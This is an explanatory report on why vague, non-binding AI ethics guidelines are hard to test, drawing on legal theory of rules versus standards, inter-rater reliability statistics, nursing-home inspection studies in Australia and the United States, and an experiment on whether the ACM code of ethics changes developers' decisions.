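# Vague, non-binding AI ethics guidelines: why they are hard to test, and how specificity trades off against judgement

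## What AI ethics guidelines are, and what it means to test them

An AI ethics guideline is a published text about how people should build or use artificial intelligence. Governments, companies, universities, charities and professional bodies have written them. Most consist of principles, meaning values such as fairness, privacy or transparency that a reader has to weigh against one another when making a decision. Most are also non-binding, so nobody breaks a law or pays a fine by ignoring them. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) quotes a fairly typical sentence from a framework by the research institute of the Chinese company Tencent: "Explain the decisions assisted/made by AI systems when appropriate."

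Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loan applications, and two of its managers read that sentence. One concludes that an explanation is appropriate whenever the bank refuses somebody, because a refused applicant has a stake in knowing why, and tells staff to put the main reasons in every refusal letter. The other worries that detailed reasons help fraudsters improve their next application, so this manager puts a general description of the system on the bank's website and gives individual reasons only to people who complain. Neither has misread the guideline, because the words "when appropriate" leave the decision to the reader. An inspector's judgement of whether the bank follows the guideline would therefore depend on which manager the inspector agreed with.

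One remedy is to write the guideline in more detail, but detail has its own drawbacks. Legal theorists had worked out many of them long before anyone wrote guidelines about AI.

### What the existing texts share

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) made the first large count of AI ethics guidelines. They collected 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016, and sorted their contents into eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Solidarity was the least common, appearing in 6.

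Corrêa and colleagues later gathered 200 documents from 37 countries and sorted their principles into 17 groups, of which the most common were much the same as in the earlier review. Almost a third of the documents date from 2018, and nearly two thirds from 2017 to 2019. Both reviews therefore describe a period of guideline writing that peaked several years before chatbots came into general use.

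The counts make the agreement look stronger than it is. Jobin and colleagues' total of 68 for "justice and fairness" covers many ideas, including non-discrimination, diversity, accessibility, and the right to challenge a decision, so a document about biased data and one about appeals both add to it. The researchers also found large differences in what the documents recommended. On transparency, some authors wanted companies to disclose source code, others the limits of the system, and others their investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Few documents defined responsibility, and different authors assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry.

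Corrêa and colleagues give further examples. In a policy paper from the Internet Society, fairness concerns AI providing social and economic opportunities for everyone. In a set of principles from New Zealand, it means that AI systems do not unjustly harm people. A lender whose system harms nobody but creates no opportunities for anyone would meet the New Zealand definition but arguably not the Internet Society's. IBM's guide recommends designing AI around the norms and values of "your user group", which could be a small, select group of customers, whereas another document in the collection refers to technology that benefits "the people".

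Two of the three Zurich ethicists later reviewed a larger set of 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020). They again found that the documents tend to share generic principles but differ sharply on what to do in practice. Because of the shared authorship, this is not really independent confirmation.

Even with shared definitions, principles can conflict. Jobin and colleagues note that removing bias seems to require ever larger and more diverse datasets, while protecting privacy means giving individuals more control over their data. Somebody who accepts both principles still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The researchers found it unclear which principles should take priority, how to resolve conflicts between them, who should enforce them, and how an organisation could comply.

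### Vague and non-binding are separate properties

AI ethics guidelines are often criticised both for being vague and for having no consequences for those who ignore them. These are separate problems, as traffic rules show. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is specific and binding. A law against driving faster than is reasonable is vague but equally binding, and a driver can lose a licence for breaking it. A sign that recommends 35 miles per hour before a sharp bend is specific but only advisory. A "drive with care" poster is both vague and non-binding.

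All four combinations are possible for AI rules too. A statute that required hiring software to be "fair", without defining the term, would be vague and binding. A company's voluntary promise to publish a test report before every release would be specific and non-binding. The sentence about explaining decisions "when appropriate" is vague and non-binding, like the poster.

Most AI ethics guidelines have no legal force. Corrêa and colleagues classed 98% of the 200 documents they reviewed as guidelines without legal obligation, and found that 4.5% proposed binding rules. (The figures add up to more than 100% because one document could do both.) This is partly because companies and charities cannot pass laws, but even among the documents that governments wrote, only 18.7% proposed anything binding.

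The vagueness of the texts is harder to measure, because the classification has no category for it. The closest category is for documents that contain practical tools, such as a self-assessment questionnaire or software for reducing bias. The preprint *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) puts 27% of its sample in that category. A questionnaire can also be vague, so this figure is a rough guide at best.

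The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Adding detail to a voluntary text leaves it voluntary, and attaching a fine to "when appropriate" doesn't help the two bank managers work out what the phrase requires.

### Rules, broad standards and the cost of deciding

Legal writers have argued for a long time over how specific a norm should be, and they use a pair of terms for it. A rule fixes in advance what to do in a described circumstance, as the 65-mile limit does. A broad standard sets a goal or a value and leaves the required action for someone to judge case by case, as "no faster than is reasonable" does. (Lawyers just write "standard". The longer phrase keeps the idea apart from technical standards, the documents that bodies such as ISO publish.)

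The most useful account of rules and standards for this report is an economic one by Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that the two differ in timing. A rule gets its content before people act, while a broad standard gets its content afterwards, when a court or other adjudicator looks at what they did. His later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997), illustrates this with pollution. A legislature can list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or it can forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

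Either way, somebody has to find out which substances are dangerous. The drafters of a rule do that work once, whereas under the broad standard every factory owner has to do it before acting, and then the court does it again. A rule therefore takes more work to write but less to use, so it is worth writing when similar cases come up often. Kaplow gives dry cleaning as an example. There are many small dry cleaners, few of them could work out the effects of their chemicals alone, and it would be wasteful for each to try. But a detailed rule about disposing of a substance that hardly anyone uses may never apply to any case.

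Invented numbers make the trade-off easy to see. Say a rule costs 100 to draft and 2 each time someone applies it, and a broad standard costs 10 to draft and 5 each time. For $n$ decisions the totals are

$$\text{rule: } 100 + 2n \qquad\qquad \text{broad standard: } 10 + 5n$$

and they are equal when $90 = 3n$, at 30 decisions. With 10 decisions the rule costs 120 and the broad standard 60. With 1,000 decisions the rule costs 2,100 and the broad standard 5,010. What counts here is how often people face the decision, and this can be very different from how often they end up in court. Kaplow notes that a rule may lead countless people to comply cheaply while producing almost no disputes.

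He also expects rules to shape conduct better than standards do. People who can look up what the law requires are more likely to comply, and less likely to avoid something harmless for fear that a court will later object. A court's subtle application of a broad standard improves conduct only if people could have predicted it.

Kaplow distinguishes timing from detail. A rule can be crude or very detailed. A broad standard can in theory take account of everything, but adjudicators have limited time and often consider only a few factors. He observes that a tax code draws far more distinctions than a jury would if asked what tax a person ought to pay.

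There is a case for setting requirements late, though. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator who does not know how expensive compliance is for firms. If the regulator waits, it can watch what firms do, infer their costs and choose a more suitable requirement. Firms that guessed wrong then have to pay to adjust, and large firms may behave strategically to influence the outcome, a problem that rules avoid. The paper discusses financial regulation, but the argument seems to apply wherever regulators know less than firms do, as is surely the case in AI.

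### What a rule gets wrong

The arithmetic above assumed that the rule and the broad standard lead to equally good decisions. Often they do not, because a rule has to pick out cases by features that someone could describe in advance. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses cases its purpose does give reason to cover. The 65-mile limit forbids 70 on an empty, dry, straight road, and permits 60 in thick fog.

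Suppose the bank adopts the stricter manager's reading as a rule that everyone it refuses gets a letter with the main reasons. The rule is over-inclusive, because someone who applied with a stolen identity would learn what gave the fraud away. It is also under-inclusive. An applicant who gets the loan at twice the usual interest rate has good reason to want an explanation, but gets none because the bank approved the loan.

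The calculation should include these mistakes. Suppose the rule produces a bad result in one case in twenty where a careful reader of the broad standard would have avoided it, and each bad result costs 20. That adds an average of 1 to the cost of each decision under the rule and moves the break-even point from 30 decisions to 45. At one case in ten, it moves to 90. At three in twenty, a decision under the rule costs 5, the same as under the broad standard, so the rule never recovers its drafting costs. Whether the rule is worth drafting therefore depends heavily on an error rate that nobody knows at the time of drafting.

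Precise wording also makes mistakes in a rule harder to correct. The law article *Rules and Reversibility* points out that the more precisely a legislature states a rule, the less room judges have to adjust it and the less incentive they have to ask whether it still suits current conditions. Kaplow mentions tax evasion as an area where more specificity in advance may also make a law easier to get around.

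### A broad standard with nobody to apply it

All of this was worked out for law, and it relies on a process that most AI ethics guidelines lack. A broad legal standard has almost no specific content at first, but gains it as courts decide cases and enforcement agencies publish their views. Kaplow describes precedent as converting a broad standard into a rule, perhaps only partly. After enough rulings about what speed is reasonable in fog, drivers and their lawyers have a fair idea of the answer. When a legal question is important and known to be open, however, Kaplow sees little sense in waiting years for a suitable case if a government could commission a study and announce a rule now.

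A non-binding guideline usually has no court or regulator behind it. *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace*, an article about a scorecard for Australian employers, quotes the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff as saying that AI ethics "lacks mechanisms to reinforce its own normative claims". This reads most naturally as a complaint about the lack of punishment. Kaplow's argument suggests that guidelines also lack a way to become more specific, because without an adjudicator there are no rulings to settle what their vague words mean. A thousand banks could apply "when appropriate" for ten years, and the phrase would still be as open as on the day it was published.

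It is also unclear whether readers would work out an answer for themselves. In Kaplow's model, people spend money on learning what the law requires only when they find it in their interest, and their main interest is avoiding a penalty. Without a penalty, a busy reader may well skip the 5 units of thought that each decision was supposed to take.

A vague guideline can still gain specific content. The body that issued it could publish worked examples or answer questions about hard cases. A company could record its own decisions and treat them as precedents. A customer could write the guideline into a contract, which a court might then have to interpret. Kaplow allows that even a text with no legal force can work almost like a rule. His example is a government study of dangerous chemicals, which people will treat like a rule if everyone knows that courts will rely on it. That example still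 depends on a court. Some authors would also object that settling cases was never the aim, as with British guidance for civil servants that sets out to teach values. But who supplies the missing content matters a good deal to anyone who does want a guideline to settle cases.

### Three ways to test a guideline

Saying that a guideline works could mean at least three things: that readers agree on what the text requires, that an outsider can see whether anyone followed it, or that it changes what people do. A guideline might do well on one of these and badly on the others, so they need separate tests.

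The basic way to test whether people agree on what a text means is to have several of them use it to judge the same cases independently, then compare their answers. The extent to which different raters give the same case the same rating is called reliability. One review of guidelines illustrates why it needs checking. Corrêa and colleagues first divided the 200 documents among ten researchers. One person then made all the final classifications because, according to their preprint, the team wanted to avoid two researchers looking at the same document in different ways. That decision suggests the team doubted that two people would classify the documents alike. Using one person makes the table consistent, but it does not show that a second careful person would have filled it in the same way.

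The plain percentage of cases on which two raters agree can mislead badly, because some agreement would happen by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

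Suppose two raters each judge whether 100 AI systems meet a guideline, and each says "met" 90 times:

| | Second rater: met | Second rater: not met |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: met | 85 | 5 |
| First rater: not met | 5 | 5 |

The two raters agree on 90 systems out of 100. Two people who each said "met" at random 90% of the time would both say "met" in 81% of cases ($0.9 \times 0.9$) and both say "not met" in 1% ($0.1 \times 0.1$), so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or about 0.44. In the table, each rater marked ten systems "not met", but only five of these were the same, so half of the systems that failed with one rater would have passed with the other.

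If each rater had said "met" only half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. So kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the wording of the guideline. When nearly every case is an easy pass, a low kappa may mean only that the sample contained too few failures to learn much from.

Compliance is conduct that matches a guideline, whatever the reason for it. Testing for observable compliance depends on what evidence an outsider could get. An inspector can read the bank's refusal letters, but it is much harder to check whether the bank thought properly about when an explanation would be appropriate. In practice, people use a countable proxy for the value, such as the number of reasons in each letter or whether a report was published.

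Proxies raise the question of validity, which is how well a rating measures what the rater wants it to measure. Two inspectors who count the reasons in a letter will agree almost every time, so the count is highly reliable. But a bank could list four reasons that no applicant understands and get full marks. Making a guideline more specific can therefore make ratings more consistent but less valid. Returning to a vague question does not necessarily help, because if inspectors disagree widely about whether a letter "really explains" the decision, many of their ratings must be wrong, whatever the right answer is.

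A guideline's effect is the difference between how people act with it and how they would have acted without it. High compliance is poor evidence of an effect. If 80% of lenders gave reasons for refusals before a guideline came out and 80% do so afterwards, compliance is 80% but the guideline probably had no effect. The cleanest test is an experiment that randomly assigns who receives the text, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Comparing conduct before and after publication is cheaper but weaker, since a new law or a scandal in the same year could account for any change. A guideline can also have an effect when compliance is low. If 10% of refused applicants get reasons from lenders who never saw the guideline, and 30% get them from lenders who did, most refusals still fall short on a strict reading of the guideline, but applicants are three times as likely to learn why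 they were refused if their lender saw it.

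## Nursing-home inspection: whether vague standards can be rated consistently

Hardly anyone has measured whether more detailed guidelines make inspectors' verdicts more consistent, for AI or for anything else. One of the few attempts concerns nursing homes. From 1987, Australian inspectors judged homes against a short list of broad standards, while American inspectors used hundreds of narrower regulations. In both countries, researchers compared the findings of two sets of inspectors in the same homes. The Australian inspectors appeared to agree with each other far more often than the American ones, although one would expect more detailed rules to produce more agreement.

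John and Valerie Braithwaite of the Australian National University made the comparison. In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), they wrote that they knew of almost no other data on whether inspectors in any industry agree with one another. They say such data are rare because agencies fear that a defence lawyer could use evidence of arbitrary judgements in court, and because the studies are expensive and disrupt the organisations being inspected.

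Unlike most AI ethics guidelines, the Australian standards were enforced by the government. Inspectors visited the homes, demanded plans for fixing faults and came back to check. In the worst cases, the federal government could withdraw a home's approval to take residents whose care it paid for. It seldom did this, but the standards were still closer to the law against unreasonable speed than to the "drive with care" poster.

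### Thirty-one broad standards

Australia introduced its 31 standards after a series of nursing-home scandals and two parliamentary inquiries. The federal government negotiated them with the states, the industry, unions and consumer groups, and wording that all of them could accept was bound to be loose. Critics called the results "motherhood statements". One standard was that homes should have a "homelike environment". Another was that "the dignity of residents is respected by nursing home staff." Inspectors had 20 pages of guidance on what to look for, but no set procedure for reaching a rating.

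The Braithwaites at first agreed with the critics. They thought inspectors could not possibly rate dignity or homeliness consistently, and they told American regulators, with some embarrassment, that Australia still had a lot of detail to add to its standards.

The researchers then tested the standards in 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria, chosen by quotas for size, ownership, state and the make-up of the inspection team. A government team of two or three people spent an average of six and a half hours in each home. At the same time, a senior nurse working for the researchers inspected the home alone and was not allowed to discuss the standards with the team. Each side rated every standard "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" before comparing ratings with the other.

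The nurse and the team independently gave the homelike environment the same rating in 88% of homes, and this rose to 94% after they discussed their differences. The researchers also added up each home's ratings to get a total score. The reliability of that score was 0.93 before discussion and 0.96 after it, where 1 would be perfect consistency. The figures from before the discussion are better evidence, because afterwards one side may have persuaded the other. A total score is also easier to agree on than its parts, because a harsh rating on one standard can cancel out a lenient rating on another.

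The researchers had told their nurses to favour homes likely to have problems, so the agreement did not come from a sample full of easy passes. The homes in the study met an average of 18 standards, compared with 23 for homes in general. The two sides agreed about as often on bad ratings as on good ones. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) reports kappas, which measure agreement corrected for chance, of 0.77 to 0.89 for the homelike environment and 0.83 to 0.87 for a standard on using restraints "correctly and appropriately".

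When the nurse and the team did disagree, about half the time it was because they had gathered different information. The other half of the time, they had interpreted the standard differently, which is what critics of vague wording worry about.

### A thousand regulations

American regulators had instead made their standards more specific and more numerous. When an inspector failed one home on a broad standard and passed a similar home, the industry complained of inconsistency and asked for tighter wording. Consumer groups wanted tighter wording too, because they thought nobody could enforce a vague standard. Lawyers and scientists also distrusted vagueness. So legislators and officials would split one standard into two, and some years later split each of those again. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal standards. The states added their own, so most inspectors had over a thousand regulations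 to check.

The Braithwaites found three American studies in which two teams had inspected the same homes:

| Place | Homes | Time between inspections | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About 30 days | State and federal teams agreed on 8% of 437 faults |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first team had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of the faults |

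The month between visits is a poor explanation for the Wisconsin result. According to an internal government memorandum, homes mostly correct faults after an inspection, so the second team should have found fewer. Instead it found many more, most of which had existed during the first visit. In Tennessee, the second team found twice as many faults as the first, even though both worked for the same state department.

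The Wisconsin researchers had also tried a simpler measure of their own, with only 11 criteria. Five two-person teams of nursing-home professionals used it in nine homes, and its reliability was 0.78. In a separate sample of 65 homes, however, scores correlated at only 0.12 with the number of faults that government inspectors had cited. American professionals could apparently agree on how good a home was if they had few enough things to judge. The official inspections either measured something else or measured the same thing badly.

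### How more rules could produce less agreement

Between 1988 and 1993, researchers on the Braithwaites' project observed 44 inspections in the United States and 59 in Australia. The Braithwaites explain the American results partly by the limits of memory. Nobody can keep a thousand regulations in mind, so inspectors forgot many altogether. One inspector said of the state regulations, "We use 10 percent of them repeatedly."

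Which regulations stayed in use was partly accidental. Some became familiar in one state because of an old enforcement case there. Use of others depended on who was on the team, since pharmacists tended to find pharmacy faults and nurses tended to find nursing faults. One team saw food problems that looked too serious to investigate before its deadline, so it rated the home's dietary standards as "met" and booked a dietician, who failed the home on many of the same standards two weeks later.

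Chance also affected how inspectors recorded the problems they did notice. They decided that something was wrong, then looked for a regulation that covered it. One inspector said, "What will we call it? How about 1220 A?" Improper use of restraints might break the rules on restraint, on following a doctor's orders, on residents' choices and on freedom of movement. Two teams could see the same resident tied to a chair, agree that it was wrong, and cite different regulations. Once the team had matched each problem to a regulation, the leader would tick "met" for every other regulation, usually without reading it.

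Legislators had written detailed rules largely to limit inspectors' discretion, but the Braithwaites argue that a long list of rules widens it. Each rule may have left little room for judgement, but inspectors could choose which one to cite. Citing a rule the home had broken last time made the fault a repeat violation. Citing a different rule for the same fault might have no real consequences, and citing both could push the home into a more serious category. Inspectors admitted that their choice depended partly on how hard they thought the home had been trying.

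The drafters hoped to make inspections consistent, but the Braithwaites describe a "reliability paradox" in which making individual rules more precise can make the inspection as a whole less reliable.

Australian inspection teams could handle their 31 standards, though not easily. After a visit, they listed the good and bad evidence for each standard. If they had too little evidence for a rating, they had to get more, because they would soon have to explain every rating to the home's managers.

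The Australian system also had inspectors go by the residents' opinions. Managers of nursing-home chains complained that two of their homes served identical food and received different ratings. The Braithwaites saw no inconsistency in this if the residents of one home liked the food and the residents of the other did not. Two inspectors can agree on whether residents are enjoying their dinner, even though they may never agree on what tastes nice.

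Precise rules sometimes forced inspectors to choose between the text and its purpose. In Chicago, an inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms with a shared toilet, which the regulations did not allow. Neither resident could use the toilet, and a move would have upset them both. He ignored the breach, but warned the managers that another inspector might enforce the rule. The rule was over-inclusive, and it produced inconsistency because sensible inspectors did not want to enforce it.

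### How much of the difference is real

The Australian figure of 88% for the homelike environment counts every rating, including cases where both sides found nothing wrong, while the 8% from Wisconsin counts only faults. Comparing them directly makes the gap look much bigger than it is.

In Wisconsin, one team cited and the other missed about 402 of the 437 faults, or 20 in each home. If the teams had 500 federal standards to rate, they agreed on roughly 480 of them, or 96%, which is higher than the Australian figure. But nearly all of that agreement was that a standard was met. At these rates, two teams citing faults at random would agree about 95% of the time, so kappa is only about 0.13.

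The Australian agreement rate can also be converted into an overlap on faults. The Australian homes failed an average of 13 of the 31 standards. If the nurse and the team agreed on 88% of all ratings, they would have disagreed on nearly four standards per home and both found fault on about eleven. Their overlap on faults would then be about 75%. This is still far above the Wisconsin and Tennessee results, but not so far above the 58% from New York and Massachusetts. That study is probably the fairest comparison, because it was the only American one in which both teams inspected at the same time, as they did in Australia, though it covered just 13 homes.

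Training may explain some of what remains. In Australia, 93% of directors of nursing, who run the homes, had attended a course on the standards. The study compared inspectors who worked in the same state, and did not test whether a team from Victoria would agree with one from Queensland. From their fieldwork, the researchers were inclined to think that there were serious problems of consistency between states. Shared training cannot be the full explanation, since the two Tennessee teams came from one department and still overlapped very little.

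A bigger difficulty is that the Australian list was both vaguer and shorter. Most of the explanation (inspectors forget rules, specialise by accident and have a choice of citations) depends on the length of the list rather than the vagueness of its wording. Separating the effects of length and vagueness would require a comparison of 31 precise rules with 31 broad standards, which neither country made.

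Some evidence suggests that raters can agree well on precise items. *Inter-rater reliability of nursing home quality indicators in the U.S* reports how closely research nurses and the homes' own nurses agreed about residents. Agreement was highest for incontinence, the most concrete item (kappa 0.78), and lower for inadequate pain management (0.50) and having little or no activity (0.23). But a short checklist of concrete items would leave out much of what makes a nursing home good or bad to live in.

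The Braithwaites accept that their claim about the two countries "may simply not be true", given the small samples and design flaws, although they would be surprised if it were false. They also think that two people who simply applied the vague wording to the same evidence would probably reach different conclusions. The consistency came from common training, attention to residents' own views, and discussion. An AI ethics guideline that a company downloads from a website usually comes with none of these.

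### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The Braithwaites suspected that Australian inspectors sometimes agreed on ratings that were wrong. One standard required homes to help residents keep control of their finances. To rate a home on it, an inspector asked the responsible staff member how the system worked, looked at the paperwork, and asked residents and visitors whether they had any problems. Two inspectors who did this would give the same rating. But if one of them also audited all the accounts and discovered that the home was defrauding people, that inspector would give a different rating, which would be the correct one.

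American inspections were more thorough in some respects. For example, inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors consistently missed such problems.

The standard on pain was a similar case. Australian inspectors rated it as met in 94% of homes, one of the highest figures for any standard. Braithwaite and colleagues believed they had seen residents in needless pain during those years. They noticed that Australian inspectors focused less than American ones on asking residents about pain and checking whether staff recorded its symptoms.

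The evidence that the Australian ratings were valid is weaker than the evidence that they were reliable. When 410 directors of nursing rated their own homes, they agreed with the inspectors on 92% of ratings. But they gave these ratings soon after an inspection, when many presumably knew what the inspectors thought.

The system's founders had meant to interpret the standards more strictly as homes improved, but by 1994 officials were treating them as minimum requirements and were proud that more homes were passing. A new government, elected in 1996, replaced the inspections with accreditation by a separate agency, which was to rely largely on fees from the homes. The Australian Government's *Quality of Care Principles 1997* (1997) set out the new accreditation standards, which covered 44 expected outcomes.

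Some of the wording stayed the same, including the requirement that residents be "as free as possible from pain", but homes passed more often. The average home had met about three quarters of the standards under the old system, whereas by the mid-2000s assessors found compliance more than 99% of the time.

Care had improved in some ways, and Braithwaite and colleagues thought homes had become better at managing pain. But they also saw ratings they considered indefensible. At one home, all three assessors privately agreed that the poor standard of care worried them, then reported no faults to the managers. Other assessors said supervisors had changed their findings without explanation. The agency's performance target was for 94% of homes to be compliant at any time, which gave it a reason to welcome good ratings.

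More detailed guidance did not end disagreement over how many homes met the standards. Inspectors had 20 pages of guidance in 1988, while a later edition of the Australian Aged Care Quality Agency's *Results and processes guide* had 102. According to official figures, 46 homes (1.6%) had some non-compliance in 2007–08. The campaign group Aged Care Crisis argues in *Aged Care in Australia 2007* that the real number was 199.

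In February 2016 auditors visited Makk and McLeay Nursing Home, part of the Oakden facility in Adelaide, and rated the home "met" on all eight outcomes for its physical environment and safety. *Effectiveness of the Aged Care Quality Assessment and accreditation framework* reproduces the audit. Oakden closed the following year after revelations of serious neglect and abuse.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, began examining the aged-care system in 2018. Low (2019) describes the "harrowing stories of neglect and abuse" it heard, and cites news reports that 45 of the 72 homes owned by the company Bupa had not met the health and safety standards. The ANMJ's *'It is unacceptable'* reports that research for the commission found Australia was publishing only three indicators of nursing-home quality.

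The commission examined a later system, so its evidence cannot show whether the ratings of the late 1980s were accurate. It also does not show that assessors under accreditation disagreed among themselves. They rated nearly every outcome as met, so they could hardly have disagreed often.

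## The ACM code of ethics: whether reading a code changes decisions

The nursing-home studies could not show how the Australian standards affected residents, because every home had to meet them and there was no comparison group. Three computer scientists at North Carolina State University had one when they studied the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society.

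The ACM adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018 for the first time since 1992. Its principles include avoiding harm, being honest and respecting privacy, much like those in AI ethics guidelines. The ACM describes the code as "intended to serve as a basis for ethical decision making". McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it serves this purpose in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, and to their knowledge were the first to do so.

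### Eleven dilemmas

The researchers first interviewed colleagues about ethical decisions they had faced at work, but concluded that people might not remember any or might not want to discuss them. So they took real dilemmas from a question-and-answer website for programmers and added some from an earlier experiment on business students. They turned these into 21 short scenarios, or vignettes, and tested them on nine graduate students. They kept 11, favouring those that divided opinion, because people don't usually need a code to answer easy questions.

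The participants were 63 undergraduates on a software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. All imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the backbone of the company's culture was the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The control group read only that the backbone was strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose between two actions in each vignette, or answered that they were unsure.

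One vignette resembled a dispute between Waymo and Uber, which were both working on self-driving cars. A Waymo engineer had taken code home and soon afterwards left to work for Uber, which later settled Waymo's lawsuit for $245 million. In the vignette, a developer could either download data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home, or stay longer at work.

| | Download the data | Unsure | Stay at work |
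|---|---|---|---|
| Students with the code | 0 | 2 | 27 |
| Students without it | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| Professionals with the code | 5 | 3 | 41 |
| Professionals without it | 6 | 3 | 47 |

Among the professionals, 84% of each group chose to stay at work. If that is what the code asks for, compliance was high but the code had no visible effect.

The other ten vignettes produced no statistically significant difference either, among students or professionals.

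### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

In small groups, chance alone can produce quite large differences, so a real effect has to be larger still to stand out. Take a choice that about half of people would make anyway. With 49 professionals who saw the code and 56 who did not, the smallest difference that the experiment would have detected four times out of five is roughly

$$2.8 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times \left(\frac{1}{49} + \frac{1}{56}\right)} \approx 0.27$$

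The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for a four-in-five chance of detection. For an effect to have that chance of being detected, the code would have had to change the share of people choosing an action by about 27 percentage points, for example from 50% to 77%. In the smaller groups of students, the change would have had to be 35 points.

Testing 11 vignettes also makes it more likely that at least one will show a large difference by chance. The researchers corrected for this, and at its strictest the correction raises the smallest difference the study could reliably detect from 27 points to about 36. It would be surprising if a short list of principles had an effect that large. An effect of 10 points would still be well worth having, but detecting it reliably on a single vignette would take about 390 people in each group.

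The largest gap among the professionals was on a different vignette about intellectual property, where 71% of those with the code and 50% of those without it chose the first option. On a single vignette, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in forty. Across 11 vignettes, the chance of at least one such gap is roughly one in four. The students showed almost no difference on the same vignette (45% and 47%), so the gap among the professionals was probably due to chance.

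McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have produced significant results, and conclude only that they "found no evidence" that the code influenced decisions. NC State's press release overstates this finding in its headline, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*.

Adding up each person's answers would have made the experiment more sensitive, but someone would first have had to decide which answer to each dilemma was the ethical one. The researchers tested only whether the two groups answered differently, so they could have missed some effects of a vague code. If reading "avoid harm" led ten people to switch from the first option to the second, and ten others to switch the other way, the code would have changed twenty decisions, but the totals would have been the same as if everybody had ignored it.

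The control group was also told that ethics matters, so the experiment measured what the ACM's text added to that message. It could not show whether both messages improved people's answers, because it had no third group that read nothing about ethics.

It is also unclear how carefully participants read the code. The study tracked this only for students. A repeat analysis excluded students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the page about the company. This removed only two people and did not change the result, but 30 seconds is not long to absorb a code of ethics. Many employees probably give their company's code about as much attention, though.

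Finally, the participants were describing what they would do, without the pressure of a deadline or a manager. A developer who refuses to write something at work may lose a promotion or a job. Under that pressure, a code might affect decisions less, or it might affect them more because the developer could cite it when refusing.

### Students who remembered Volkswagen

Another vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company sold diesel cars with software that detected regulators' tests and reduced pollution only during them. After the questionnaire, participants could say whether they had recognised any news stories. Nineteen students mentioned Volkswagen, and none of them had said they would write test-evading software. The response counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students, or 27%, had said they would. McNamara and colleagues report a p-value of .013, meaning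 that a difference at least this large would arise about 1.3% of the time if the two groups were equally willing to write it.

The experimenters suggest that developers might make better decisions if someone helped them see parallels with infamous cases. In a short review of the experiment, *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, Anandayuvaraj (2022) notes the small sample but likes the idea of using such cases as lessons.

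A remembered case may teach more than a principle. A developer who has read "avoid harm" still has to work out that a few lines of code for passing a test could harm anybody. The Volkswagen case shows the connection, much as a legal precedent shows how a rule applies, because such code led to an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States and a bill of $30 billion.

But the vignette was so similar to the real case that students only had to recognise it. Remembering Volkswagen may not help someone decide how much data to collect from an app's users. The students may also have learned mainly that Volkswagen got caught, which is a reason to avoid cheating when detection is likely, but perhaps not otherwise.

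The statistical evidence is fragile too. If one of the 19 students had agreed to write the software, the p-value would have been about .09, above the usual .05 threshold. The study also didn't randomly assign which students remembered the scandal, and students who follow news about their industry may care more about ethics.

The question about news stories came last, so the answers to the vignette may have affected who mentioned Volkswagen. A student who had just agreed to write test-evading software had a reason not to mention the scandal. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned it, although far more of them must have heard of it. By the same reading of the counts, 21 professionals in each group said they would write the software, which is 43% of those who had seen the ACM code and 38% of those who had not.

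A better experiment would randomly give some students the Volkswagen story and others a statement of principle, then ask both groups about a different kind of dilemma. It would need about 80 students in each group to detect a fall from 27% to 10% in the share who make the worse choice.

### Having a code and enforcing it

Studies of codes in other fields are more encouraging. McNamara and colleagues list six that found people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. One of those two was the experiment on business students whose design McNamara and colleagues adapted for their own study.

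A meta-analysis combines many studies, which helps when each is too small to be informative alone. One such analysis, the dissertation *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009), found that codes had a positive, significant effect on ethical decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement and support from senior managers. Schell-Busey recommends regulation that relies mainly on persuasion and keeps penalties in reserve, an approach taken from John Braithwaite, one of the two researchers who compared nursing-home inspections.

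A year later, *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) found no detectable link between the mere existence of a code and unethical choices at work, but did find fewer unethical choices where employers enforced one. The two meta-analyses disagree about whether having a code helps, though both found that enforcing one does.

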